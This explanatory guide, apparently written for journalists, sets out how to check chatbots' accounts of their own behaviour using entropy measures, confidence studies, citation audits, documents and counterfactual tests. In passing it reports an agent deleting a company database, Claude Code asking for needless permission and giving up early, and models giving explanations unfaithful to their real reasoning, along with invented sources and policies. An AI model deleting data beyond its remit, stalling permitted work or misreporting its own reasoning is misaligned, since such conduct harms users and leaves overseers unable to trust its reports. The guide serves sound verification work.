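*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports tests of a model that runs on users' own devices. The model invented answers to 69.1 per cent of 110 questions with false premises and refused only 0.7 per cent of 150 answerable ones. A checker needs both figures, since the low refusal rate alone would make the model look reliable.

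A correct rejection can still contain inventions. Jung and Gonen read 64 correct rejections and found false information about a related subject in 17.2 per cent of them. For example, a chatbot might deny that source braiding exists but then invent "citation blending" as the method the company uses instead.

The rate at which models accept nonsensical questions differs widely between models and changes quickly. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports on a benchmark in which models from every developer accepted them at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. Newer Claude models then challenged more than 70 per cent of them, and later more than 90 per cent, while GPT and Gemini models remained less likely to object. A checker should therefore run the control on the same product that gave the account, preferably on the same day.

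### Asking again in fresh sessions

If a chatbot has no information about the cutoff, it may give 0.62 in one conversation and 0.7 in the next. At least one of these is wrong if both describe the same version of the assistant. Similarly, Grok gave incompatible reasons for its suspension, so they could not all be true. Each repeat of the question needs a new conversation, with saved memory turned off, because a model that can see its first answer is likely to build on it.

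Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measurement. They use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to select tokens. This narrower definition excludes a baseless answer that a model gives every time.

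The method has three steps. The first is to ask the same question several times; Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers. The second is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The third is to compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how spread out the answers are:

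$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

In the version that needs no access to the model's internals, $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the journalist asks five times why the assistant left out the newspaper and gets five different reasons, each group has a share of 0.2:

$$H = -5 \times 0.2 \times \ln 0.2 = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$$

| How five answers divide | Entropy in nats |
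|---|---|
| All five give the same reason | 0 |
| Four agree and one differs | 0.50 |
| Three agree and two give other reasons | 0.95 |
| All five differ | 1.61 |

The highest possible score rises with the number of answers, from 1.61 for five to 2.30 for ten, so scores from samples of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 79 per cent at ranking right answers above wrong ones, where guessing would score 50. An entropy measure that counted differences in wording as uncertainty scored 69 per cent. The models, versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, are now old, and the questions had short answers.

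Longer accounts need another step, because a model asked twice for the same biography may describe the person's family the first time and their career the second. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. They used a model to write questions that each claim would answer, collected three new answers to each question, and measured how closely the answers agreed with one another and with the original claim. The journalist can check rows of the table the same way, by asking in a new session what cutoff, if any, the company has published.

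Grouping answers takes judgement. In one published example, some answers gave 1 October 1998 as the launch date of a television service and others gave only 1998. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. A checker who decides in advance whether "about 40 per cent" and "40 per cent" count as the same answer will be less tempted to group them to suit a conclusion.

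### Why agreement does not show truth

Suppose a model has no information about its reasons and picks evenly among five plausible ones. The chance that it gives the same reason in four sessions is

$$5 \times 0.2^4 = 0.008$$

or 0.8 per cent. Four matching answers would be strong evidence against this kind of guessing. But suppose another model has equally little information and favours one stock reason, such as wanting to show the most reliable sources, 90 per cent of the time. The chance that it gives the stock reason four times running is $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, or about 66 per cent. A model that accurately reported its reasons would also agree with itself, so repetition cannot distinguish it from the second model.

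Models sometimes repeat the same wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected trivia and science questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 repeats. On these questions, semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones at about chance level or worse, scoring between 0.36 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. On errors that varied between repeats, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more.

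When a model gives a wrong answer, asking it again seems less likely to reveal the error if the model is using a reasoning mode. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. On a set of 500 maths problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 38 per cent of the time without reasoning and 51 per cent with it. The rate rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so it didn't make their answers less reliable overall.

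Tan and colleagues suggest using a second model, because models tend to differ in the errors they make consistently. Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors. However, the study used questions with definite answers. Models may share stock explanations more often, since different developers train on much of the same writing about why software does things. If two chatbots both attribute the missing newspaper to "reliability", they may have learned the same phrase.

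Disagreement between answers is more useful, but it can have causes other than confabulation. A search tool may return different pages each time, the company may update the model between sessions, or two different reasons may both be partly right. The checker should record the date, the product's version and the displayed sources with each answer.

### Signs in the text

Chatbot users often check an answer for signs that it was made up. Researchers have tested a few of these signs, but others are untested folklore.

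The idea that invented numbers tend to be round is mostly folklore. Researchers have measured roundness in the confidence figures that models state, which are a different kind of number. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, models gave these figures in multiples of five, and above 80 per cent, whether or not the answer was right. Even for confidence figures, roundness is a poor guide to quality. In a life-expectancy test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded 90 per cent of its figures and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 49 per cent, yet Claude's were closer to the true probabilities. Checking for roundness would also miss the invented 0.62, and could cast doubt on a real limit of five citations, which is the sort of number an engineer would choose.

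The idea that internal code names are significant is also lore. Companies use such names, and a chatbot may repeat a real one from published code or a news report. "Heron" is mainly useful to the journalist as an exact search term. If the search finds nothing, the name could be either invented or secret.

When a chatbot calls a detail "confidential", it explains in advance why nobody can find a source. It also raises the question of how the chatbot got the information. An operator can put private material in a system prompt, so a chatbot could have confidential details about its own product. It is much less likely to have them about a rival's product. A checker should treat the detail as unsupported even if the chatbot calls it confidential.

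Research on how easily models retract answers counts against treating a retraction as a sign that the answer was invented. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes an audit of more than 40,000 questions about films and novels. The models wrote true and false statements, judged them, and answered again after a nudge from the user. Some held up poorly under the nudges, and Claude held up best. Because of sycophancy, a model may withdraw a correct answer as readily as an invented one. The journalist can test this by challenging a claim already confirmed from a document. If the chatbot retracts that too, its retraction of the 0.62 doesn't help show whether the number was invented.

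Fluency doesn't help identify a confabulated explanation either. The models in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* answered questions with false premises as fluently as questions with sound ones.

A sign that works in one setting may reverse in another. Althoubi found that when a model's reasoning mode was off, a higher internal probability for an answer predicted that it was correct. When the mode was on, a higher probability predicted that the answer was wrong. The skill of spotting one chatbot's inventions by their style therefore probably transfers poorly.

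### Stated confidence

Asking a model how sure it is takes a few seconds, and researchers have tested the answers extensively. A model's stated confidence can be accurate in two senses. The model is well calibrated if the claims it gives 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. It ranks claims well if right ones tend to get higher figures than wrong ones, even when all the figures are too high. Ranking is more useful for deciding which claims to check first.

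In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked people and chatbots to estimate their scores before and after several tasks. One task was to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches, and another was to answer 22 two-option trivia questions.

| Task and participant | Correct answers | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches: people | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 |
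| Sketches: ChatGPT-4 | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 |
| Trivia: people | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 |
| Trivia: ChatGPT-4o | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 |
| Trivia: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 |
| Trivia: Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 |
| Trivia: Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 |

Gemini identified fewer than one sketch in 20 and afterwards estimated it had got more than 14 right. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's summary by Bittel, reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations after a task. That fits the sketch results but not the trivia results, where both Claude models' estimates became more accurate and the people's average estimate moved further from their score. Sonnet was also underconfident, so the study doesn't show that chatbots in general overrate themselves.

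In a study published in 2026, Michael and colleagues found that the average stated confidence of 11 models was 88 per cent, but their answers were right 79 per cent of the time. The models were most overconfident on hard questions. The hardest version of the life-expectancy test asked for a person's age at death to within a year. The models put the chance that their guesses were right at 34.2 per cent, but the real chance was 9.6 per cent.

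ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 questions with four options each. They used the Brier score, the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and honestly states 25 per cent would score

$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$$

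Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the single human tester's 0.105. Five models did worse than the honest guesser.

A quarter of the questions could be answered only by someone who had seen a particular object or event, such as a question about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. These are the closest to the question about an unpublished formula, and the results were encouraging, because the better models mostly stated about 25 per cent, which amounts to "I don't know". But the prompt explicitly asked for a probability, whereas the journalist who asks how the ranking works gets prose, in which the model may express no doubt.

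A newer model's estimates of its own chances were also somewhat informative on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, then attempt 87 of them. Its estimates scored 0.714 at ranking the problems, where guessing would score 0.5.

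It is therefore worth asking for a separate confidence figure for each claim. A low figure is a useful warning, as Cash also advises in Bittel's article, but a claim with a high figure still needs checking, particularly on a hard question. These studies all compared confidence with known answers, which a checker doesn't have for a claim about motive. If Replit's agent had stated 95 per cent confidence that it panicked, nobody could have worked out whether the figure was too high.

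## How to check an account against documents, code and the developer

After splitting the chatbot's account into claims, the journalist needs evidence for each one from somewhere other than the chatbot. The first of five places to look is any source the account names, since exposing a bad citation often takes only a few minutes.

| Source, in order | What it can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
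| The source the account names | Whether that source exists and contains the claim | Whether the source is right |
| System card and product documentation for the exact version and date | Published features, limits and test results | Unpublished mechanisms and later changes |
| Published code and prompts | The wording of an instruction, or what a piece of code does | Whether the live product uses the same text, and whether the model obeys it |
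| Logs | What a system received and did, and when | Why it did so, and anything the log leaves out |
| The developer's own statement | Company policies and unpublished facts | Faults the developer hasn't found, and motives it would rather not discuss |

Anyone can consult the first three. Logs and the developer come later because logs often belong to a user or an operator who must agree to share them, and a developer may not answer. A developer will also find it harder to avoid a question about one sentence on a dated page than a general request to explain the product.

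### Versions, prompts and logs

Official documents change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists corrections made on 6 and 10 February. One lowered a test score from 70.7 to 70.6 per cent. Another added "frontier" to a commitment about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, so the commitment now covers fewer models. A chatbot that quoted the earlier wording would match the original document but not the current one. The checker should record the version and date of every page, and look for an archived copy when the account describes an earlier product.

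A published prompt shows what the developer told the model to do but not whether the model obeyed, as the PocketOS case made clear.

When checking an account against logs, it helps to separate the counts from their explanation. The *Claude Code EAP Report* analyses one user's 518 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Ordinary code computed most of the report's numbers, while language models classified the tasks and drafted the prose. Because the report discloses this, readers can accept a count without accepting its interpretation.

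### How citations mislead

Many chatbots attach links to their answers, which makes their claims look checked. Two large studies from 2025 measured how often the sourcing was wrong.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools and published the results in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025) explains the design. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool a passage from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They counted an answer as completely correct only if all four items were right.

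The AI search tools answered more than 60 per cent of the queries incorrectly. eWeek gives error rates from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. According to Fortune (2025), the tools rarely admitted uncertainty, and Computing's *AI search engines plagued by inaccuracy* reports that they frequently made up links. However, the tools had to trace a passage to its article, which is a different task from finding a page that supports a claim.

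The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested ordinary answers to questions about the news, which is closer to the journalist's situation. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* describes a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters, in 18 countries and 14 languages, rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Press Gazette reports that they rated 2,709 answers, in May and June, on five criteria that included accuracy and sourcing.

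EBU (2025) reports that 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue and 31 per cent had serious sourcing problems. The sourcing problems include missing and misleading attributions as well as incorrect ones, so the rate of false citations alone must be lower. The full report by the EBU and BBC gives a rate of serious sourcing problems of 72 per cent for Gemini and less than 25 per cent for each of the other assistants. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17 per cent.

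These rates come from 2025 products answering questions about news, so they are a poor guide to how often a current chatbot miscites a page about an AI system. According to ASIS International, a BBC study from February 2025 found significant issues in 51 per cent of answers to questions about BBC news, and the comparable figure had fallen to 37 per cent in the later study.

If a cited link is dead, the chatbot may have invented it, or the company may have moved the page. The journalist can often find out which by searching for the exact title and checking a web archive. A live page may not mention the claim, as when a chatbot cites a real company post about spam as the source for the 0.62 cutoff. The journalist should search that page for the number, then read it for the same idea in other words.

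A model may also have written the page, even on an official site. OECD's *AI Search Engines Fabricate News Citations, Undermining Publishers* (2025) includes a summary, marked "AI generated", of the Tow Center test. According to this summary, more than 60 per cent of responses contained "wrong or broken links", but that figure counted wrong answers of any kind, such as a wrong headline or date. An article on the EBU study, Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *The 2025 EBU-BBC study exposes a deep and persistent misalignment*, has the byline "by ChatGPT-4o". Both pages disclose their use of AI, but others may not.

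Articles with named authors can also be wrong. Tsimitakis (2025), in *AI Assistants Threaten News Integrity and Public Trust, Major Study Finds*, writes that the EBU study covered four languages and found accuracy issues in 45 per cent of answers. The study covered 14 languages and found major accuracy issues in 20 per cent of answers. A chatbot could cite this article correctly and still be wrong about the study, so the journalist should follow each citation back to its origin and count pages that repeat the same report as one source.

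### What it means to find nothing

Suppose the journalist searches properly and no page supports the claim. How much that matters depends on how likely a true claim of that kind is to appear in public documents. Let $p$ be the probability of the claim before the search, and $d$ the chance that the search would find documentation if the claim were true. Assume that a false claim leaves nothing to find. Then

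$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

If the claim starts at 40 per cent and a true one would be documented 90 per cent of the time, an empty search lowers it to about 6 per cent:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.1}{0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6} \approx 0.06$$

If a true claim would be documented only 20 per cent of the time, the probability stays near 35 per cent:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6} \approx 0.35$$

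When a company's documentation doesn't mention a claimed product limit, that is usually strong evidence against the claim. If the search assistant allowed free users only ten questions a day, customers would run into the limit and ask about it, so the company would have good reason to put it on a help page. The same check would have given strong evidence against Cursor's invented one-device policy.

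A ranking formula is a trade secret, so the developer probably wouldn't publish the cutoff even if the chatbot had it right. Finding nothing about the 0.62 cutoff therefore hardly changes the probability that it is real. That probability was already far below 40 per cent, because many cutoffs are possible and the chatbot had no way of knowing the real one.

An empty search can never make a claim more likely, even if the chatbot says that the formula is secret.

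The value of $d$ also depends on how thorough the search is. If companies document 90 per cent of such limits but a hurried search finds only half of the relevant pages, $d$ falls to 0.45, and the claim in the first calculation ends up with a probability of 27 per cent instead of 6 per cent.

### The developer as a witness

The developer's staff can read the code and internal logs, so they are the best-informed sources on many claims. Because they also have customers to keep and secrets to protect, their word is most convincing when it goes against the company's interest, such as when they admit a fault. The exact wording of a denial matters, because a company can truthfully deny one claim without denying a similar one. Staff can also be sincerely wrong about their own product.

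In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes reports that it ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work.

### How users explained Claude Code's decline

The most detailed complaint was a report on GitHub. According to VentureBeat, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD, filed it on 2 April. The report analysed 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of Claude's written reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. It found that Claude had begun to edit code after reading less of it, and that its estimated depth of reasoning had fallen sharply since February. TechRadar reports that cases of Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for needless permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. The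 report linked the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users.

Claude had written the report. A Hacker News commenter quoted its statement that it was "produced by me — Claude Opus 4.6 — analyzing my own session logs". The model was explaining the product it ran in, though it had logs to work from. StanAngeloff, who posted the report to the forum, wrote in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that it "sounds very plausible" but added a caution about AI-generated text. Artificial Intelligence Pulse then repeated the report's findings in *Claude Code’s Performance Degrades Significantly for Complex Engineering Tasks Following February Updates* (2026).

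Forum user noxa, who said he was the report's author, claimed that Anthropic now varied the amount of thinking with the load on its computers and had hidden the reasoning so that nobody would notice. Others suspected a general shortage of computing power. According to VentureBeat, this seemed credible because Anthropic had tightened usage limits at peak hours on 26 March "to manage growing demand".

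Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.3 per cent in an earlier run of BridgeBench, a test of how often models make things up, and 68.3 per cent on 12 April. Some users took the drop as proof that the model had got worse, but Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first run had 6 tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks they shared, the score fell only from 87.6 to 85.4 per cent.

### What Anthropic said first

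Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, disputed the report's main conclusion. He wrote that the February change hid the reasoning but did not reduce it. Transcripts saved on a user's computer would therefore lack the reasoning, and a Claude model analysing them might not detect that it had taken place. If he was right, the report was wrong to treat the missing reasoning as a change in behaviour.

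Cherny also named two changes that did affect thinking. In February, Opus 4.6 began to adjust how long it thinks, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting to medium. He told users who wanted more thinking to raise the setting.

On X, he replied "This is false" to the claim that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code, and said the company had announced the new default in the changelog and in a dialog box. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) does list the medium default for Max and Team subscribers under 4 March. Nolan reports that many users still felt the company had not drawn enough attention to it.

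After reading five transcripts a user had submitted, Cherny changed part of his diagnosis. Posting again as bcherny, he wrote that those sessions had used high effort on every request, so the new default could not have caused the problem. He also wrote that Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made things up, such as a software version. He suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. One user who did so reported a huge improvement, and another got similarly poor results.

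The logs showed which effort level those sessions had used, but not whether adaptive thinking had caused the fabrications. Neither user's report was a controlled comparison.

### The faults Anthropic acknowledged

On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default effort lowered from high to medium | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
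| 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeatedly discarded Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| 16 to 20 April | An instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100 | A 3 per cent drop on one evaluation |

The bug also made Claude less able to explain its earlier edits. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so on later turns it can read why it made an edit. In an affected session, Claude kept working with less and less of that reasoning available. If a user asked about an earlier edit, Claude's answer would have had less basis than usual, and the wording might not have shown this.

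Anthropic's checks had missed the faults. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff and the public were using different builds. Employees who doubted the complaints in early April may therefore have been sincere.

The timing of a later denial is more awkward, because it came the day after Anthropic released the fix for the bug. VentureBeat reports that on 11 April another employee, Thariq Shihipar, wrote that Anthropic does not degrade its models to serve demand and had found no evidence for the strongest claims. His statement could still be true, since the bug was an accident, and no public record shows whether he knew about it.

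The changelog would not have helped an outsider much. Its entry for the version that fixed the bug doesn't mention the fix, and its entries for 16 April don't mention the word limit, so $d$ was low for changes of this kind. Anyone who took these omissions as evidence that nothing had changed would have been wrong both times.

### What the admission left open

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the software around the models caused those problems. InfoQ found that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely matched Anthropic's account, though that account did not confirm all her claims.

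The symptoms fit better than the explanations. The report dated the fall in reasoning to February, before any of the three changes, and was published two weeks before the word limit was introduced. Noxa said he had set effort to maximum, in which case the lower default should not have affected him. The bug could have affected his sessions only in the last week before the report. Either the February decline largely reflected reasoning missing from the logs, as Cherny suggested, or it had a cause that Anthropic did not list.

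Adaptive thinking is not on Anthropic's list, though Cherny had suspected it. It does appear in some circulated explanations. *Claude Code's Feb–Mar 2026 Updates Quietly Broke Complex Engineering*, by Zhang, names it as one of three causes, of which only the effort default is also on Anthropic's list. Zhang credits the community with working out these causes, but all three had appeared in Cherny's first reply.

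The theory about computing power also remains open. Anthropic wrote that it had lowered the default effort to reduce long delays, and added that this helped users stay within their usage limits. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure. But no public document shows that the shortage of capacity led Anthropic to reduce the default amount of thinking.

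The company had deliberately lowered the default, which it could truthfully describe as a change to the product and not to the model. Its assurance that it "never intentionally" degrades its models therefore doesn't rule out such a change.

LeadDev quotes a technology executive who noted that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. For most of that time, users could be fairly confident that something was wrong but had no reliable way to find out what.

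### Claude's bedtime reminders

In May, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* that hundreds of Reddit users had described Claude urging them to get some rest, sometimes at 8:30 in the morning.

Some users thought Anthropic had added the reminders for their wellbeing, and others thought the company wanted to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers both explanations unlikely because Claude has no information about how much a person has used it. That objection is weak because Claude could follow a standing instruction to suggest breaks without that information. The article also cites a deal for more than 300 gigawatts of computing capacity, but it presumably means megawatts, since 300 gigawatts is roughly the output of 300 large nuclear reactors.

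Two outside experts offered other explanations. Jan Liphardt of Stanford suggested that Claude was repeating phrases from its training text, which contains a lot about people needing sleep. Leo Derikiants, who runs an AI research lab, suggested that the cause was either a hidden system prompt or a tendency to wrap up when a conversation nears the length limit. He added that a definite answer would need research by Anthropic.

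Anthropic did not immediately reply to the reporter, but Sam McAllister, a member of its staff, wrote on X that the behaviour was "a bit of a character tic" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models. His post confirms that the reminders were real and suggests that nobody had planned them as a feature. But calling the behaviour a "character tic" doesn't explain what causes it.

The system-prompt theory is the easiest to check when a developer publishes its prompts, as xAI does for Grok. The training theory is much harder to check because outsiders can't see the training text or its effect on the weights.

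### Wording the result

Four labels cover the possible results of a search. Each label needs a source and a date so that a reader can repeat the check.

| Result | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A source with access to the fact supports the claim | "Anthropic's changelog confirms a medium default for Max and Team subscribers from 4 March 2026." |
| Contradicted | Such a source shows that the claim is false | "The two BridgeBench runs had 6 and 30 tasks, which contradicts the claim that they were the same test." |
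| Undocumented | A search of named places found nothing | "The company's help pages and blog contain nothing about a 0.62 cutoff." |
| Unknowable from outside | The evidence, if any exists, is not public | "Outsiders cannot tell whether a shortage of computing power influenced the new default." |

If a claim is marked "confirmed", the report should say who confirmed it, since a company's word about its own motives is weaker evidence than a dated entry written before the dispute. An "undocumented" claim may still be true, because a company may not disclose a real limit, as Fortune reported of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A claim marked "unknowable from outside" can become checkable if the company opens its records or a court obtains them.

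One sentence may need two labels. In "Claude Code got worse because Anthropic was short of computing power", the decline is confirmed, but the cause is unknowable from outside.

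## How to test an account by what it predicts

Sometimes a search neither confirms nor contradicts a claim. The rival company has published nothing on whether its search assistant favours newer pages, and its press office may never reply. But the claim implies something about how the assistant will behave, and the journalist can still test that by using it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, base their test on the principle that someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at predicting what the model does with similar inputs. If an account names the real cause of a behaviour, changing that cause should change the behaviour, while changing something the account treats as irrelevant should not. Checking these predictions against the target system's own outputs avoids the problem that Jacovi and Goldberg raised about human raters, who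 can judge only whether an explanation sounds right.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including its first argument and then adds its second. With the arguments 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

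The names "max" and "min" may have led Gemma to misstate the range. If so, renaming them should prevent the mistake. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses to the original script. When the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone, it did so in only 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", brought the mistake back, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

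A failed prediction counts against an account more clearly than a successful one counts for it. Suppose the assistant favours citing pages that many other sites link to. If someone thought it favoured famous newspapers, they would predict many of its citations correctly, because famous newspapers attract links, but they would be wrong about the cause.

### Setting up the test

The test has four steps:

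1. Write down the prediction, and what would count as a failure, before running anything.
2. Change one feature of the input.
3. Run many trials with the original input and many with the changed one.
4. Compare the account's predictions with those of a rival account and with guesses made without any account.

The journalist could test the chatbot's claim that recency carries 25 per cent of the weight by changing the date on one article. They could paste six short articles on one subject into the search assistant, ask it a question and tell it to cite two of them, then compare how often it cites one article when that article is dated last year and when it is dated this week. The claimed weight is too vague to imply an exact result, so the journalist has to write down a prediction beforehand, such as a rise of at least 20 percentage points. Otherwise, any rise could be taken as confirmation,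 and if nothing changed, the chatbot could reply that reputation had outweighed the date.

For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing a behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. They excluded edits that fell in between.

It is hard to change only one feature. Adding a sentence to an article also makes the article longer and may draw attention to it. The journalist can check for these effects with a control edit, which is another change of the same size that the account treats as irrelevant, such as a different byline. If the control edit increases the assistant's citations of the article by the same amount, the date was probably not the reason.

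Repeated trials are necessary because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The drop from 26 to 1 in the Gemma experiment is far too large to be chance. But a rise from 15 citations in 30 trials to 18 would mean very little. If a system cites the article half the time, two batches of 30 trials will differ by three or more citations about half the time, even if the system hasn't changed. Each trial needs a fresh session, as with repeated questions.

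A good rival account is that the assistant prefers whichever article comes first. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers favoured the right-most stockings and never mentioned position, so position is worth checking whenever a choice is made from a list. If the newest article is always at the top, both accounts predict the same choice. The journalist can tell them apart by changing the dates but not the order, and then the order but not the dates.

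Even a clear result would apply only to pasted articles. When the assistant searches the web, separate software may select the pages before the model reads anything, and that software could treat dates differently.

These experiments measure what a system tends to do, so they are harder to apply to a single past event. The PocketOS agent said it deleted the database one afternoon in April 2026 to "fix" a credential mismatch. Someone could build a harmless copy of the company's staging environment and run the same task 30 times with the faulty credential and 30 times with a working one. If the agent deleted data only when the credential failed, that would lend some support to its stated motive. It would also support the simpler account that credential errors make deletion more likely, since both predict the same result. The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" is even harder to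 test, because it isn't clear what panic predicts.

### A worked count

The dating experiment tests one claim. To test a whole account, a checker needs an observer, either a person or another language model. The observer sees an input, the target system's response and an altered input, and predicts how the system will respond to the altered input. The observer makes one set of predictions without the account and another with it.

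The observer has to predict what the system will do, which may differ from what it should do. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns its predictor that assuming a correct answer "will NOT work", because the target model makes mistakes. A human observer who sees each altered input twice may remember the first guess, so using separate people for the two sets is safer.

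Suppose the journalist prepares 100 altered inputs. The observer predicts 62 responses correctly without the account and 71 with it.

| | Right with the account | Wrong with the account |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 54 | 8 |
| Wrong without it | 17 | 21 |

The account made no difference to 75 of the predictions. Among the other 25, it turned 17 wrong predictions into right ones and 8 right ones into wrong ones. If the account were worthless, each of those 25 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The two-sided sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 8:

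$$p = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{8} \binom{25}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{25} \approx 0.11$$

A worthless account would produce a split this uneven about one time in nine, so a gain of nine correct predictions in a hundred isn't strong evidence that the account helped.

If the same proportions held on 300 altered inputs, the account would improve 51 predictions and worsen 24. The same test would then give a probability of about 0.002, so luck would be an unlikely explanation.

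| Altered inputs | Improved | Worsened | Gain in accuracy | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 8 | 9 points | 0.11 |
| 300 | 51 | 24 | 9 points | 0.002 |

The gain is the same size in both rows, and a report of the test should give it alongside the probability. Mayne and colleagues express the gain as a share of the improvement that was possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}} = \frac{0.71 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} \approx 0.24$$

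NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, and $\text{Acc}$ is the share of correct predictions. An account that makes every prediction correct scores 1, a useless one scores 0, and a misleading one scores below 0. In the example, the account removed about a quarter of the observer's errors.

The sign test assumes the inputs are independent, so a hundred small variations on one question about one article do not count as a hundred separate tests. It also assumes the checker is testing only one account. If the journalist collected 20 worthless accounts from different chatbots and tested each one, the chance that at least one would pass at the usual threshold of 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$.

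### Stated reasons that misled

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues (2023), is the best-known early evidence against models' explanations. In one experiment, the researchers gave models a multiple-choice question preceded by worked examples, with the options in the examples arranged so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on the real question, even when it was wrong. They wrote step-by-step arguments for the wrong answer and did not mention the pattern.

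The models in that study, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are long out of date. Mayne and colleagues note that planted cues now mislead models less often. Such experiments can therefore find fewer unfaithful explanations, even if models have not become better at explaining themselves.

In the same 2025 research that traced why Claude 3.5 Haiku declines some questions, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked at how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

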